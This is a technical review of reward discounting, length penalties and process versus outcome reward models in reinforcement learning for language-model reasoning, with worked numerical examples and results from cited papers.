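This is a practical problem because steps usually vary in length. When preparing the training data for x1, Besta and colleagues noticed that the model separated its steps with blank lines, and they put an end-of-step marker at each one. The discount therefore depends on how often the model starts a new paragraph. If training rewarded using fewer steps, the model could learn to write longer paragraphs instead of shorter solutions.

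Discounting per token instead of per step can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one candidate leads to a correct answer after three more steps of 200 tokens each, and another after six more steps of 50 tokens each. With γ = 0.95 per step, the first scores 0.86 and the second 0.74. But the first needs 600 tokens and the second only 300, so any discount per token would put the second ahead.

The equivalent discount per token is the discount per step raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in a step. For steps of 50 tokens, 0.95 per step is equivalent to 0.95^(1/50) ≈ 0.99897 per token, and both leave about 60% of the reward after ten steps, or 500 tokens. If a developer copied 0.95 into a system that counts tokens, the fraction left after 500 tokens would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹², and every prefix that far from the end would score practically zero.

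When steps differ in length, discounting per token keeps the score from depending on where the boundaries between steps fall. The designer still has to decide which tokens to count. Ayoub and colleagues count only the tokens in the reasoning, not those the model needs to present its answer. They discount the reward for correctness but not the separate reward for correct formatting.

Solutions from reasoning models are so long that even small discounts can greatly reduce the reward at the start. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 7,462 tokens in its correct solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. γ has to be about 0.99991 per token for half of the reward to remain at the start of a solution that long. If the same solution consisted of 50-token steps,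 a discount of 0.95 per step would leave about 0.05% of the reward at the start, and 0.99 per step would leave 22%. Besta and colleagues keep γ between 0.95 and 1 in x1 to avoid penalising long reasoning too heavily, but a γ of 0.95 would still penalise a solution of this length very heavily.

### Rewards of 0 and 1, or −1 and +1

Without discounting, it makes no difference to a ranking whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −1. With discounting it does. If R is 1 or 0, the other reward is 2R − 1, and its state value is

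2V(sₜ) − E[γ^(T−t) | sₜ]

where V is the value under the 0/1 reward. When γ = 1, the second term is always 1, so it can't affect the order of the candidates. When γ is below 1, it depends on the length of every rollout, including those that fail. For a failed rollout it is the only term left, and it moves closer to zero as the rollout gets longer.

When a wrong answer earns −1, discounting makes a slow failure score higher than a fast one. At γ = 0.9, a wrong answer after 2 more steps is worth −0.9² = −0.81, while one after 20 more steps is worth −0.9²⁰ = −0.12. Under the 0/1 reward, both are worth 0.

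The effect can change the sign of a score. After a2, 80% of rollouts end in a wrong answer. With the −1/+1 reward and γ = 0.9, a2 has a Q-value of −0.53 if the failed rollouts take 2 further steps and +0.02 if they take 20, although the chance of success is 20% in both cases.

A candidate that always fails can even score higher than one that is sometimes correct. Suppose candidate C fails after 20 more steps, and candidate D finishes in 2 more steps and is correct 40% of the time. C scores −0.12 and D scores 0.81 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.16, so a search program using these scores would continue with C. Under the 0/1 reward, C scores 0 and D scores 0.32.

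The x1 system combines a final reward of −1 or +1 with a γ of 0.95 to 1, so it has this problem whenever γ is below 1. At γ = 0.95, the two failures, after 2 and 20 more steps, are worth −0.90 and −0.36. Besta and colleagues want discounting to discourage redundant steps, but in solutions that fail, it encourages them. They prefer a range from −1 to +1 partly because it can express degrees of correctness, but x1's final reward takes only the two extreme values.

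*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) introduces a reward that depends on both correctness and length. Correct solutions earn more when they are shorter, but wrong solutions are penalized more when they are shorter, to encourage the model to think for longer when it is unlikely to be right. This made the length of solutions more stable during training and improved accuracy. With enough training, though, the model began to lengthen its work on hard questions by repeating itself, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition.

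In the same experiments, solutions became longer when the researchers lowered the reward for correct answers relative to the reward for wrong ones. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, since the two rewards determine how confident the model has to be before answering is worthwhile. With −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a correct one, answering now has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Below that, a discount gives the model a reason to put off its answer. With 0 and 1, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the model has no reason to delay an answer that is unlikely to improve.

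Negative rewards can favor longer incorrect responses even when γ = 1. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The model's responses grew longer as the training loss fell. The researchers attribute this to λ, a separate parameter of the training algorithm that reduces the influence of later predictions.

### Reasons for discounting

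Much of reinforcement learning requires discounting because a task, such as controlling a robot, may run indefinitely, and an endless sum of rewards can be infinite unless γ is below 1. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't apply to text, which always ends. The literature offers several other reasons to discount rewards over reasoning steps.

The most straightforward reason to discount is a preference for short solutions. Besta and colleagues contrast reasoning with board games, where a long win is as good as a short one. The discount factor γ sets the strength of this preference. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes (1 − γ)/γ as an interest rate, which is 5.3% at γ = 0.95. At that rate, an extra reasoning step is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.053.

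Ideally, length would matter only as a tie-breaker between equally accurate policies, but discounting can favor a shorter, less accurate policy. In a small example from Ayoub and colleagues, one policy always succeeds in three or four steps, while another takes only two steps but sometimes fails. If the first is equally likely to take three or four steps and the second succeeds 80% of the time, the second has the higher score whenever γ is below about 0.86.

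They also prove that, for any finite set of policies and a fixed maximum length, there is a threshold below 1 above which this does not happen. For every γ between the threshold and 1, the policies with the best discounted score have the highest success rate in the set and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful solutions on average. The threshold depends on the problem and the set of policies, so a γ that is safe for one problem may be too low for another. For a neural network, the threshold may be extremely close to 1, because small changes to the weights can produce a policy that is very slightly less accurate but gives somewhat shorter solutions.

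A preference for early solutions can also be expressed without discounting. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) set a budget of H tokens and give a reward of 1 for every token from the first correct solution to the end of the budget. A solution at token T earns H − T + 1, so each token of delay reduces the reward by 1, whereas discounting reduces it by a fixed percentage. The choice between accuracy and speed then depends on the budget. With steps in place of tokens, this reward favors candidate A if the budget is below 39 further steps and candidate B if it is above.

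Discounting can also be seen as a penalty for each step. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting, while Fatemi and colleagues consider such penalties much riskier than discounting. The two have almost the same effect when nearly every rollout succeeds. They differ on failed rollouts, because the penalty applies to every rollout, while discounting a 0/1 reward leaves a failed rollout's reward at 0.

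Suppose a model can give up immediately or work for 20 more steps with a 5% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, working has an expected reward of 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 and giving up has 0, so training would teach the model to give up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 instead of the penalty, working has an expected reward of 0.05 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.018, which is still higher than 0. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model may stop early to avoid the penalty instead of solving the problem. They add that one penalty is unlikely to suit all problems because their solutions differ so much in length. They also warn that, with discounting, a reward too many steps away has almost no influence, so the model may fail to learn from correct answers that require long reasoning.

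A discount factor can also represent the risk of interruption. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. If there were a 10% chance at each step that someone would shut down the computer, a1's score of 0.729 would be the probability that the model gets through the two steps after a1 without interruption and reaches the correct answer.

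This interpretation assumes that the risk is known and is the same at every step. If the risk were constant within a chain but equally likely to be 1% or 20% per step, the chance of surviving 10 steps would be 51%, and 20 steps 41%. A constant γ that gave 51% at 10 steps would give 26% at 20. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* adds that a constant γ may be inaccurate if termination depends on the state or the action.

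With language models it usually depends on both, since the model's output determines when a solution ends. The risk of being cut off jumps from zero to certainty at the maximum length. A discount models this limit poorly, because it lowers the score of solutions that fit easily and still gives credit to solutions that don't fit at all. The undiscounted success probability handles the limit correctly, as in the case where V(s) fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Discounting for interruptions would make sense if they were random, for example if users often stopped the model before it had finished.

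Economics, the source of much of the theory of discounting, offers little further support for discounting over reasoning steps. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that existing frameworks typically deal with income or consumption over time, and that most formal justifications assume outcomes are certain. When a model samples its next step, the outcome is uncertain, even though adding the sampled text to the prefix is deterministic.

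Besta and colleagues also argue that discounting reflects uncertainty, because a reward further in the future is harder to predict. But a success probability already includes that uncertainty. Suppose a solution needs ten more steps, and the model has a 97% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of success is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Multiplying by another 0.97 for each step would give about 0.54 and count the same risk twice.

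The argument might instead be that the value model's predictions could be less reliable early in a solution. It is reasonable to correct for this by moving unreliable predictions towards the typical success rate, but discounting moves them towards zero. If the only information about a prefix were that 62% of similar attempts succeed, the best score would be 0.62. With 20 steps to go, a γ of 0.95 would reduce this to 0.22. The −1/+1 reward is slightly better because a score of zero then corresponds to a success rate of 50%, though that may not be the typical rate either. With either reward, the size of the adjustment depends on the number of steps left, not on the value model's accuracy.

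Besta and colleagues add that discounting stabilises learning by reducing the reliance on distant rewards. But when the only reward comes at the end, discounting can also add noise. For example, a candidate that always succeeds in either 1 or 19 further steps has a reward of 1 in every rollout when γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is either 0.9 or 0.14, so a training algorithm needs more rollouts to estimate the average.

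In training, a discount factor also controls how far back from a reward the credit or blame extends. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* gives each type of reward its own γ. A penalty for repetition worked best with a low γ, which concentrates the penalty on the tokens around the repetition. At γ = 0.9 per token, for example, a token 22 positions before the penalty receives less than a tenth of it. The reward for a correct answer needed a higher γ, because the step that made the answer possible may have come thousands of tokens earlier.

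## What discounting does to the length and accuracy of reasoning

Few developers discount the reward when they train reasoning models. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, and they described using smaller values to control length as largely unexplored. Developers who want shorter solutions usually add a separate rule. ThinkPrune, for example, gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit as training goes on.

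Without discounting or a similar control, training can make solutions longer for little benefit. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) cite QwQ, which writes up to 13 solutions before giving a final answer. If extra attempts keep raising accuracy, a reward based only on accuracy doesn't favor stopping, so they propose discounting the reward by the length of the reasoning.

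Best-of-N sampling, in which a program samples N solutions and a verifier picks one, illustrates the effect. Suppose each solution is correct 30% of the time, the verifier always recognises a correct one, and every solution sampled multiplies the reward by 0.95. Accuracy then rises steadily with N, but the discounted score rises and then falls.

| Solutions sampled | Accuracy | Discounted score |
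|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Six solutions give the best score here. On an easier problem, where each solution is correct 90% of the time, two solutions give the best score, so the same discount allows more work on harder problems.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest training one model with several discount factors, each paired with its own instruction, so that users could choose the trade-off themselves. A prompt such as "Work as quickly as possible" would go with a strong discount, and a prompt to take as much time as needed with a weak one. This was only a proposal, and their curve comes from rescoring an existing experiment, so neither shows what a model learns when its reward is discounted.

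### Accuracy first, length second

Ayoub and colleagues give the main theoretical argument that discounting can shorten solutions without reducing accuracy. The argument uses Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the best discounted score for every γ between some threshold and 1. A policy that is best at γ = 0.9 but scores lower than another at γ = 0.99 and above is not Blackwell optimal.

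A policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1 must be as accurate as any available. The deduction for length shrinks to zero, but a difference in success rates stays the same size, so the more accurate policy eventually has the higher expected discounted reward. If two policies are equally accurate, only the deductions differ, and the policy with shorter reasoning has the higher reward.

The table shows this for three policies whose successful solutions always have the same length.

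| Success rate | Tokens | Score at γ = 0.9999 | Score at γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 0.8562 | 0.8955 |
| 90% | 400 | 0.8648 | 0.8964 |
| 89% | 100 | 0.8812 | 0.8891 |

The least accurate policy scores highest at γ = 0.9999, but the 400-token policy scores highest at γ = 0.99999, which is the result a developer would want. The top-scoring policy changes at about γ = 0.99996.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a threshold always exists by noting that each policy's score is a polynomial in γ. The scores of any two policies are therefore either identical or cross only a limited number of times. With finitely many policies, there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking no longer changes. The proof assumes a maximum length and a reward of 1 or 0 that depends only on the final answer.

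The assumption of finitely many policies is the hardest to satisfy, because a network's weights can vary continuously. With infinitely many policies, the crossings could keep getting closer to 1, with no last crossing. Ayoub and colleagues respond that a model in use can choose its most likely token every time. There are only finitely many such policies, because there are finitely many prefixes and tokens.

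They also calculate a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough for these policies, but it approaches 1 so quickly as the number of possible prefixes grows that it is useless for choosing γ in practice. The theorem also concerns the best policy in the set, which training may not find.

### Shorter solutions at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage of every token in that solution.

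Their reward for a solution with K reasoning tokens is

γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point when the discount also applied to the tokens that present the answer. The model sometimes omitted formatting tags that the answer checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Discounting can also make a model stop its reasoning early, before it has learned to reason briefly. To slow this change, the policy was penalised for moving away from a reference policy, which was regularly replaced with the current one. Because discounted models write less, the number of rollouts was adjusted where necessary so that the discounted and undiscounted models trained on similar amounts of text.

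| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
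| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

On GSM8K and MATH, solutions became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Phi-4's solutions became 33% to 43% shorter across four tests. On the same tests, the solutions of a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters became 14% to 22% shorter.

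Phi-4's large point gains on AMC and AIME come from tests with only 40 and 30 problems, so ten points on AMC is four problems. Extra rollouts may also have helped the discounted models, since a larger group gives GRPO a better estimate of the average reward.

The researchers chose γ separately for each model and dataset. Among the discounted runs whose training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted run, they picked the one with the shortest responses. The test results therefore show that a suitable γ exists and that its benefits carry over to new problems, but not that a γ picked in advance would work. When the researchers varied γ for Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, smaller values reliably shortened the responses but could also lower accuracy. They suggest a bisection search for γ, which means repeating the training run until accuracy starts to fall.

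### When early steps lose their credit

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports much worse results from discounting. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on long solutions from QwQ. Correctness and repetition had separate discount factors, and the paper gives the accuracy for six combinations.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
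|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

A mild discount on the repetition penalty helped on three of the four tests. Discounting the reward for correctness hurt on all four, and with γ = 0.99 the model was less accurate than before reinforcement learning.

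With a lower γ for correctness, the model wrote "alternatively" more often and quickly abandoned approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer. The researchers suggest this happened because the early steps received too little credit. Solutions could be up to 14,336 tokens long, and a step 2,000 tokens before the answer receives about 14% of the reward at γ = 0.999 and almost none at γ = 0.99.

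In the Llama experiments, the credit for token t is proportional to γ^(T−t), so it shrinks with distance from the end of the solution. Ayoub and colleagues' experiments instead multiply the reward once by γᴷ, which is smaller for longer solutions, and give every token in a solution the same credit.

Only the equal split follows the discounted objective exactly. The distance-based version would give the same update if each token's contribution were also multiplied by γᵗ, because every token would then have the same weight, γᵗ × γ^(T−t) = γᵀ. The formula in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* leaves out the γᵗ, which gives late tokens most of the influence.

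The rewards also complicate the comparison. The discount applied to the penalties for wrong answers and for exceeding the length limit, so a low γ weakened those as well. The correctness reward already favored shorter correct solutions, so a discount could add less incentive for brevity.

### Longer solutions and tasks with tools

Ayoub and colleagues set response limits ranging from 786 to 4,096 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning models write. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) ran the closest test on a model that reasons at length. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to begin each response by choosing one of three modes. A correct answer always earns a reward of 1 in the long mode, while in the two brief modes the reward starts higher and falls with every token.

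| Tokens in a correct response | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These rewards give a γ of about 0.99984 per token for NoThink and 0.99994 for Short. On MATH-500, the average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On the easier GSM8K, the model used 76% fewer tokens. The two brief modes also had hard limits of 1,024 and 3,000 tokens, so discounting wasn't the only cause of these changes.

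Kassenaar and colleagues also point out that combining γᴷ with GRPO can make training reinforce a tiny reduction in length as strongly as a correct answer. Suppose a group contains four correct solutions, with discounted rewards of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.985, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.005, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two correct and two wrong solutions, rewarded 1, 1, 0 and 0, gets the same advantages. The researchers solve this by leaving out the division, which makes the advantages ±0.005 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second.

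The problem arises however close γ is to 1. Without discounting, the solutions in an all-correct group receive identical rewards, so the group produces no update. Ayoub and colleagues' theorem describes the best policy for the discounted objective, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group contributes to training. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that GRPO with this division will put accuracy first.

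For agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools over many turns, the evidence is against discounting. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several applications. After every turn, they reran the checks that decide whether the task is complete, and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the agents took fewer turns but failed more of the hard tasks. Agents of all three sizes did better without discounting (γ = 1).

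A discount of 0.95 per turn leaves only 21% of the reward after 30 turns. An agent also can't shorten its work as freely as a model writing out a calculation. If a task requires changes in four applications, the agent has to make all four.

Ma and colleagues blame the same discount for the poor results of GiGPO, a method that uses γ = 0.95 by default. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57.0% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75.0% for plain GRPO, even though GiGPO received the additional progress rewards.

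### A discount that depends on length

A fixed discount per segment treats a ten-token segment and a thousand-token segment alike. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, instead make the discount for each segment depend on its length. They divide a solution into 8 or 16 segments, placing the boundaries where the model is uncertain about the next token. Segment k has length Lₖ and discount

γₖ = max(γmin, 1 − (Lₖ / Lref)(1 − γmin))

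The discount falls linearly from nearly 1 for a very short segment to γmin, normally 0.9, for a segment at or above the reference length Lref, which the developer sets.

The discount enters the advantage through a potential-based term, which rewards a rise in the potential Φ:

Aₖ = R + α(γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ))

α sets the weight of this term and is 0.3 in the experiments. To estimate Φ, Ai and colleagues make the model answer immediately from each segment boundary, usually within 16 tokens, and record how often it is right. Φ is therefore not the state value. A prefix that has found the right method but not done the arithmetic can have a high state value and a low Φ.

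Suppose a segment of length Lref raises Φ from 0.5 to 0.75. The term in brackets is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175. If the segment were half as long, γₖ would be 0.95 and the term would be 0.2125. A full-length segment that raised Φ from 0 to 0.25, an equal increase, would give a term of 0.225. The formula favors short segments and increases that start from a low Φ. Ai and colleagues call the amount lost to discounting a "reasoning tax".

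Potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged only if they use the same discount as the main reward. Here R has no discount, so the penalty changes the objective, as its designers intended. They prove a weaker guarantee, which they call task consistency, that any correct solution scores higher than any wrong one if α is below 0.5. This holds because a correct solution totals at least 1 − α and a wrong one at most α.

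This prevents a short wrong answer from earning more than a long correct one, but a slightly less accurate policy that writes shorter segments could still have a higher average than the most accurate policy. With 8 segments, R contributes 8 to the total for a correct solution, and the tax can remove up to 8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24, or 3% of that.

Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with plain GRPO and with MRT, an earlier method that rewards progress without a length discount. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

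| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens with all three models. But much of the saving doesn't require a discount, since MRT used 14% to 24% fewer tokens than GRPO. A better test of the length-dependent formula is to replace it with a fixed γ of 0.9. On AIME 2024, this change increased SHAPE's token use from 6,164 to 6,955 and lowered its accuracy from 37.1% to 36.5%. The formula therefore saved about 11% of the tokens and made little difference to accuracy.

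A lower γmin shortened solutions further, but performance collapsed at 0.7. Ai and colleagues argue that the collapse was mathematically inevitable. They estimate Φ from eight rollouts, so a step can raise it from 7/8 to 1. The term in brackets is positive for that step only if γₖ is above 0.875, and a lower γₖ penalises the step even though it improved the solution.

The paper's own results weaken this explanation. A γmin of 0.8 is also below 0.875, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only to 36.3%. Moreover, in a correct solution, R = 1 keeps the whole advantage positive even when the bracketed term is negative.

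### Discounts and explicit length penalties

A small penalty per token works much like a discount on problems the model usually solves, but on hard problems it can train the model to stop before solving them. Discounting penalizes length less on hard problems. At γ = 0.9999, 100 extra tokens lower the expected reward by about 0.01 on a problem the model always solves, but by only about 0.001 on one it solves 10% of the time.

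Discounting puts pressure on each problem in proportion to the chance of success, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This contradicts Kassenaar and colleagues, who criticise discounting for putting the same pressure on every problem. A penalty that applies only to correct solutions has nearly the same effect, because its average over all attempts is also proportional to the chance of success.

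With either approach, training can discourage a correct solution. Suppose a group has three correct solutions, with rewards of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 after an adjustment for length, and one wrong solution with a reward of 0. The average is 0.6, so the longest correct solution has an advantage of −0.1. *SmartThinker* (2026) avoids this by limiting the weight λ of its length reward in each group:

λ ≤ (share of wrong solutions) / (average length reward − lowest length reward)

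The length reward is zero for wrong solutions and zero or negative for correct ones. If every solution in the group is correct, the limit is zero unless all the length rewards are equal. Any pressure to be brief on a problem the model always solves therefore discourages some correct solutions.

Explicit penalties are as sensitive to their settings as discounts are. In *ExpThink* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 with the default penalty, but only 7.9% when the penalty was too strong. A penalty weaker than the default raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most tests but made responses over 50% longer.

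*Know When to Stop* (2026) objects to any penalty based on token count, because it penalises necessary reasoning as much as repetition. The paper instead proposes detecting when a model drifts away from an answer it has already reached. The same objection applies to discounting, because γᴷ depends only on the number of tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalises a long solution by its token count, but only if the model already solves the problem and has also produced a shorter solution. Responses became 20% to 40% shorter, with similar or higher accuracy. Although the training used only mathematics problems, the model's answers to programming and general-knowledge questions became shorter too.

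## Expected success, step correctness and the policy being predicted

The scores described so far all predict whether a solution will succeed, with or without a discount for length. Other models estimate whether each step is correct, and researchers call both kinds process reward models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term for models that evaluate the current step, and use "value models" for those that predict the final outcome. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a process reward as the probability that the final answer will be correct. The same step can score high on one measure and low on the other, so readers can't tell much from a score of 0.2 unless they know which kind it is.

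### Three scores for one step

The immediate reward is what the model receives for a step as soon as it writes it. In the examples so far, this reward is zero until the last step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also describes step-level rewards, which the model receives at the end of each reasoning step. A developer who uses them has to decide what they should measure, usually correctness or expected success.

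Correctness depends only on what the model has already written. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the text before it, and a prefix is wrong if it contains any wrong step. A wrong prefix therefore stays wrong, whatever the model writes next. Expected success depends on what the model will probably write next, so it can fall and then recover.

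The table applies all three scores to the counting problem, with γ = 1 as in the rest of this section.

| Latest step | Immediate reward | Prefix correct? | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: subtract the 16 multiples of 6 | 0 | yes | 0.9 |
| Decide to list the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 | 0 | yes | 0.1 |
| a2: add 50 and 33 to get 83 | 0 | no | 0.2 |
| After a2, notice the double counting and count the 16 multiples of 6 | 0 | no | 0.9 |
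| State 67, having worked out 50 + 34 − 17 | 1 | no | 1 |

The listing method in the second row is sound. There are 33 such integers, and 100 − 33 = 67. But suppose the policy nearly always misses a number in a long list, so it finishes correctly only 10% of the time. A program that must continue with this policy would do better to choose the incorrect step a2 than the correct one.

In the fourth row, the model has almost repaired its mistake. Its chance of success is as high as it was after a1, but the false total of 83 is still in the prefix. The last row is the solution whose two miscounts cancel out.

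Models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to check solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had at least one wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two benchmarks contain olympiad-level problems.

### What outcome and process reward models estimate

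An outcome reward model learns from the results of finished solutions. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 is an early example. Such a model's prediction at the last token estimates whether the answer is correct. Any predictions at earlier tokens estimate expected success, because the training label is how the solution eventually turned out.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of model with one trained on human judgments of each step. People marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion. The labels therefore reflect some judgment of usefulness as well as correctness, but they don't predict what a particular model will write next. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000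 solutions.

The step labels stop at the first mistake, which simplifies the comparison between the two kinds of model. Step labels and an outcome label give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the position of the first mistake.

Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and used each reward model to pick one solution per problem. The process reward model's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

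The two large models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large process reward model supplied the step labels in place of people. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels worked noticeably better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

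Human labels are expensive, so many developers now label steps from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, an early dataset of this kind, popularized a method in which a program samples rollouts from each step and records how many succeed. The fraction that succeed estimates the step's Q-value under the policy that writes the rollouts.

| Model | Training label | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | whether the finished solution has the right answer | correctness of the answer at the last token, expected success before that |
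| Process reward model with human labels | a person's judgment of each step | whether the step is correct and reasonable |
| Process reward model with outcome labels | results of rollouts from each step | expected success under the policy that wrote the rollouts |

Some developers convert the results into yes-or-no labels by counting a step as correct if any of eight rollouts succeeds. These labels still depend on the policy, even though they look like correctness labels. Step a2 would count as correct with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The listing step, which really is correct, would count as wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

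### Locating the first error

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one. It has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could see a reference solution. A solution was included only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the position of the error, which excluded about 30% of solutions. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because a later step may follow logically from a false number, which makes its correctness debatable.

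The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that don't. A model that approves everything gets 0, and so does a model that never approves a complete solution.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, each on a different kind of label. The first set of labels came from rollouts, the second from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged every step of the same solutions, and the third from PRM800K, which humans labelled. They tested the three models on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, where only the final answer counts.

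| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgments by a larger model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for locating errors, even though there were far fewer of them. The comparison between rollout labels and the larger model's judgments is cleaner because only the labels differ. Rollout labels did better than the larger model's judgments on the easy problems and much worse on the hard ones. On best-of-8, the three models ranked in the reverse order, but the differences were small and all three did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

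The gap is widest for solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

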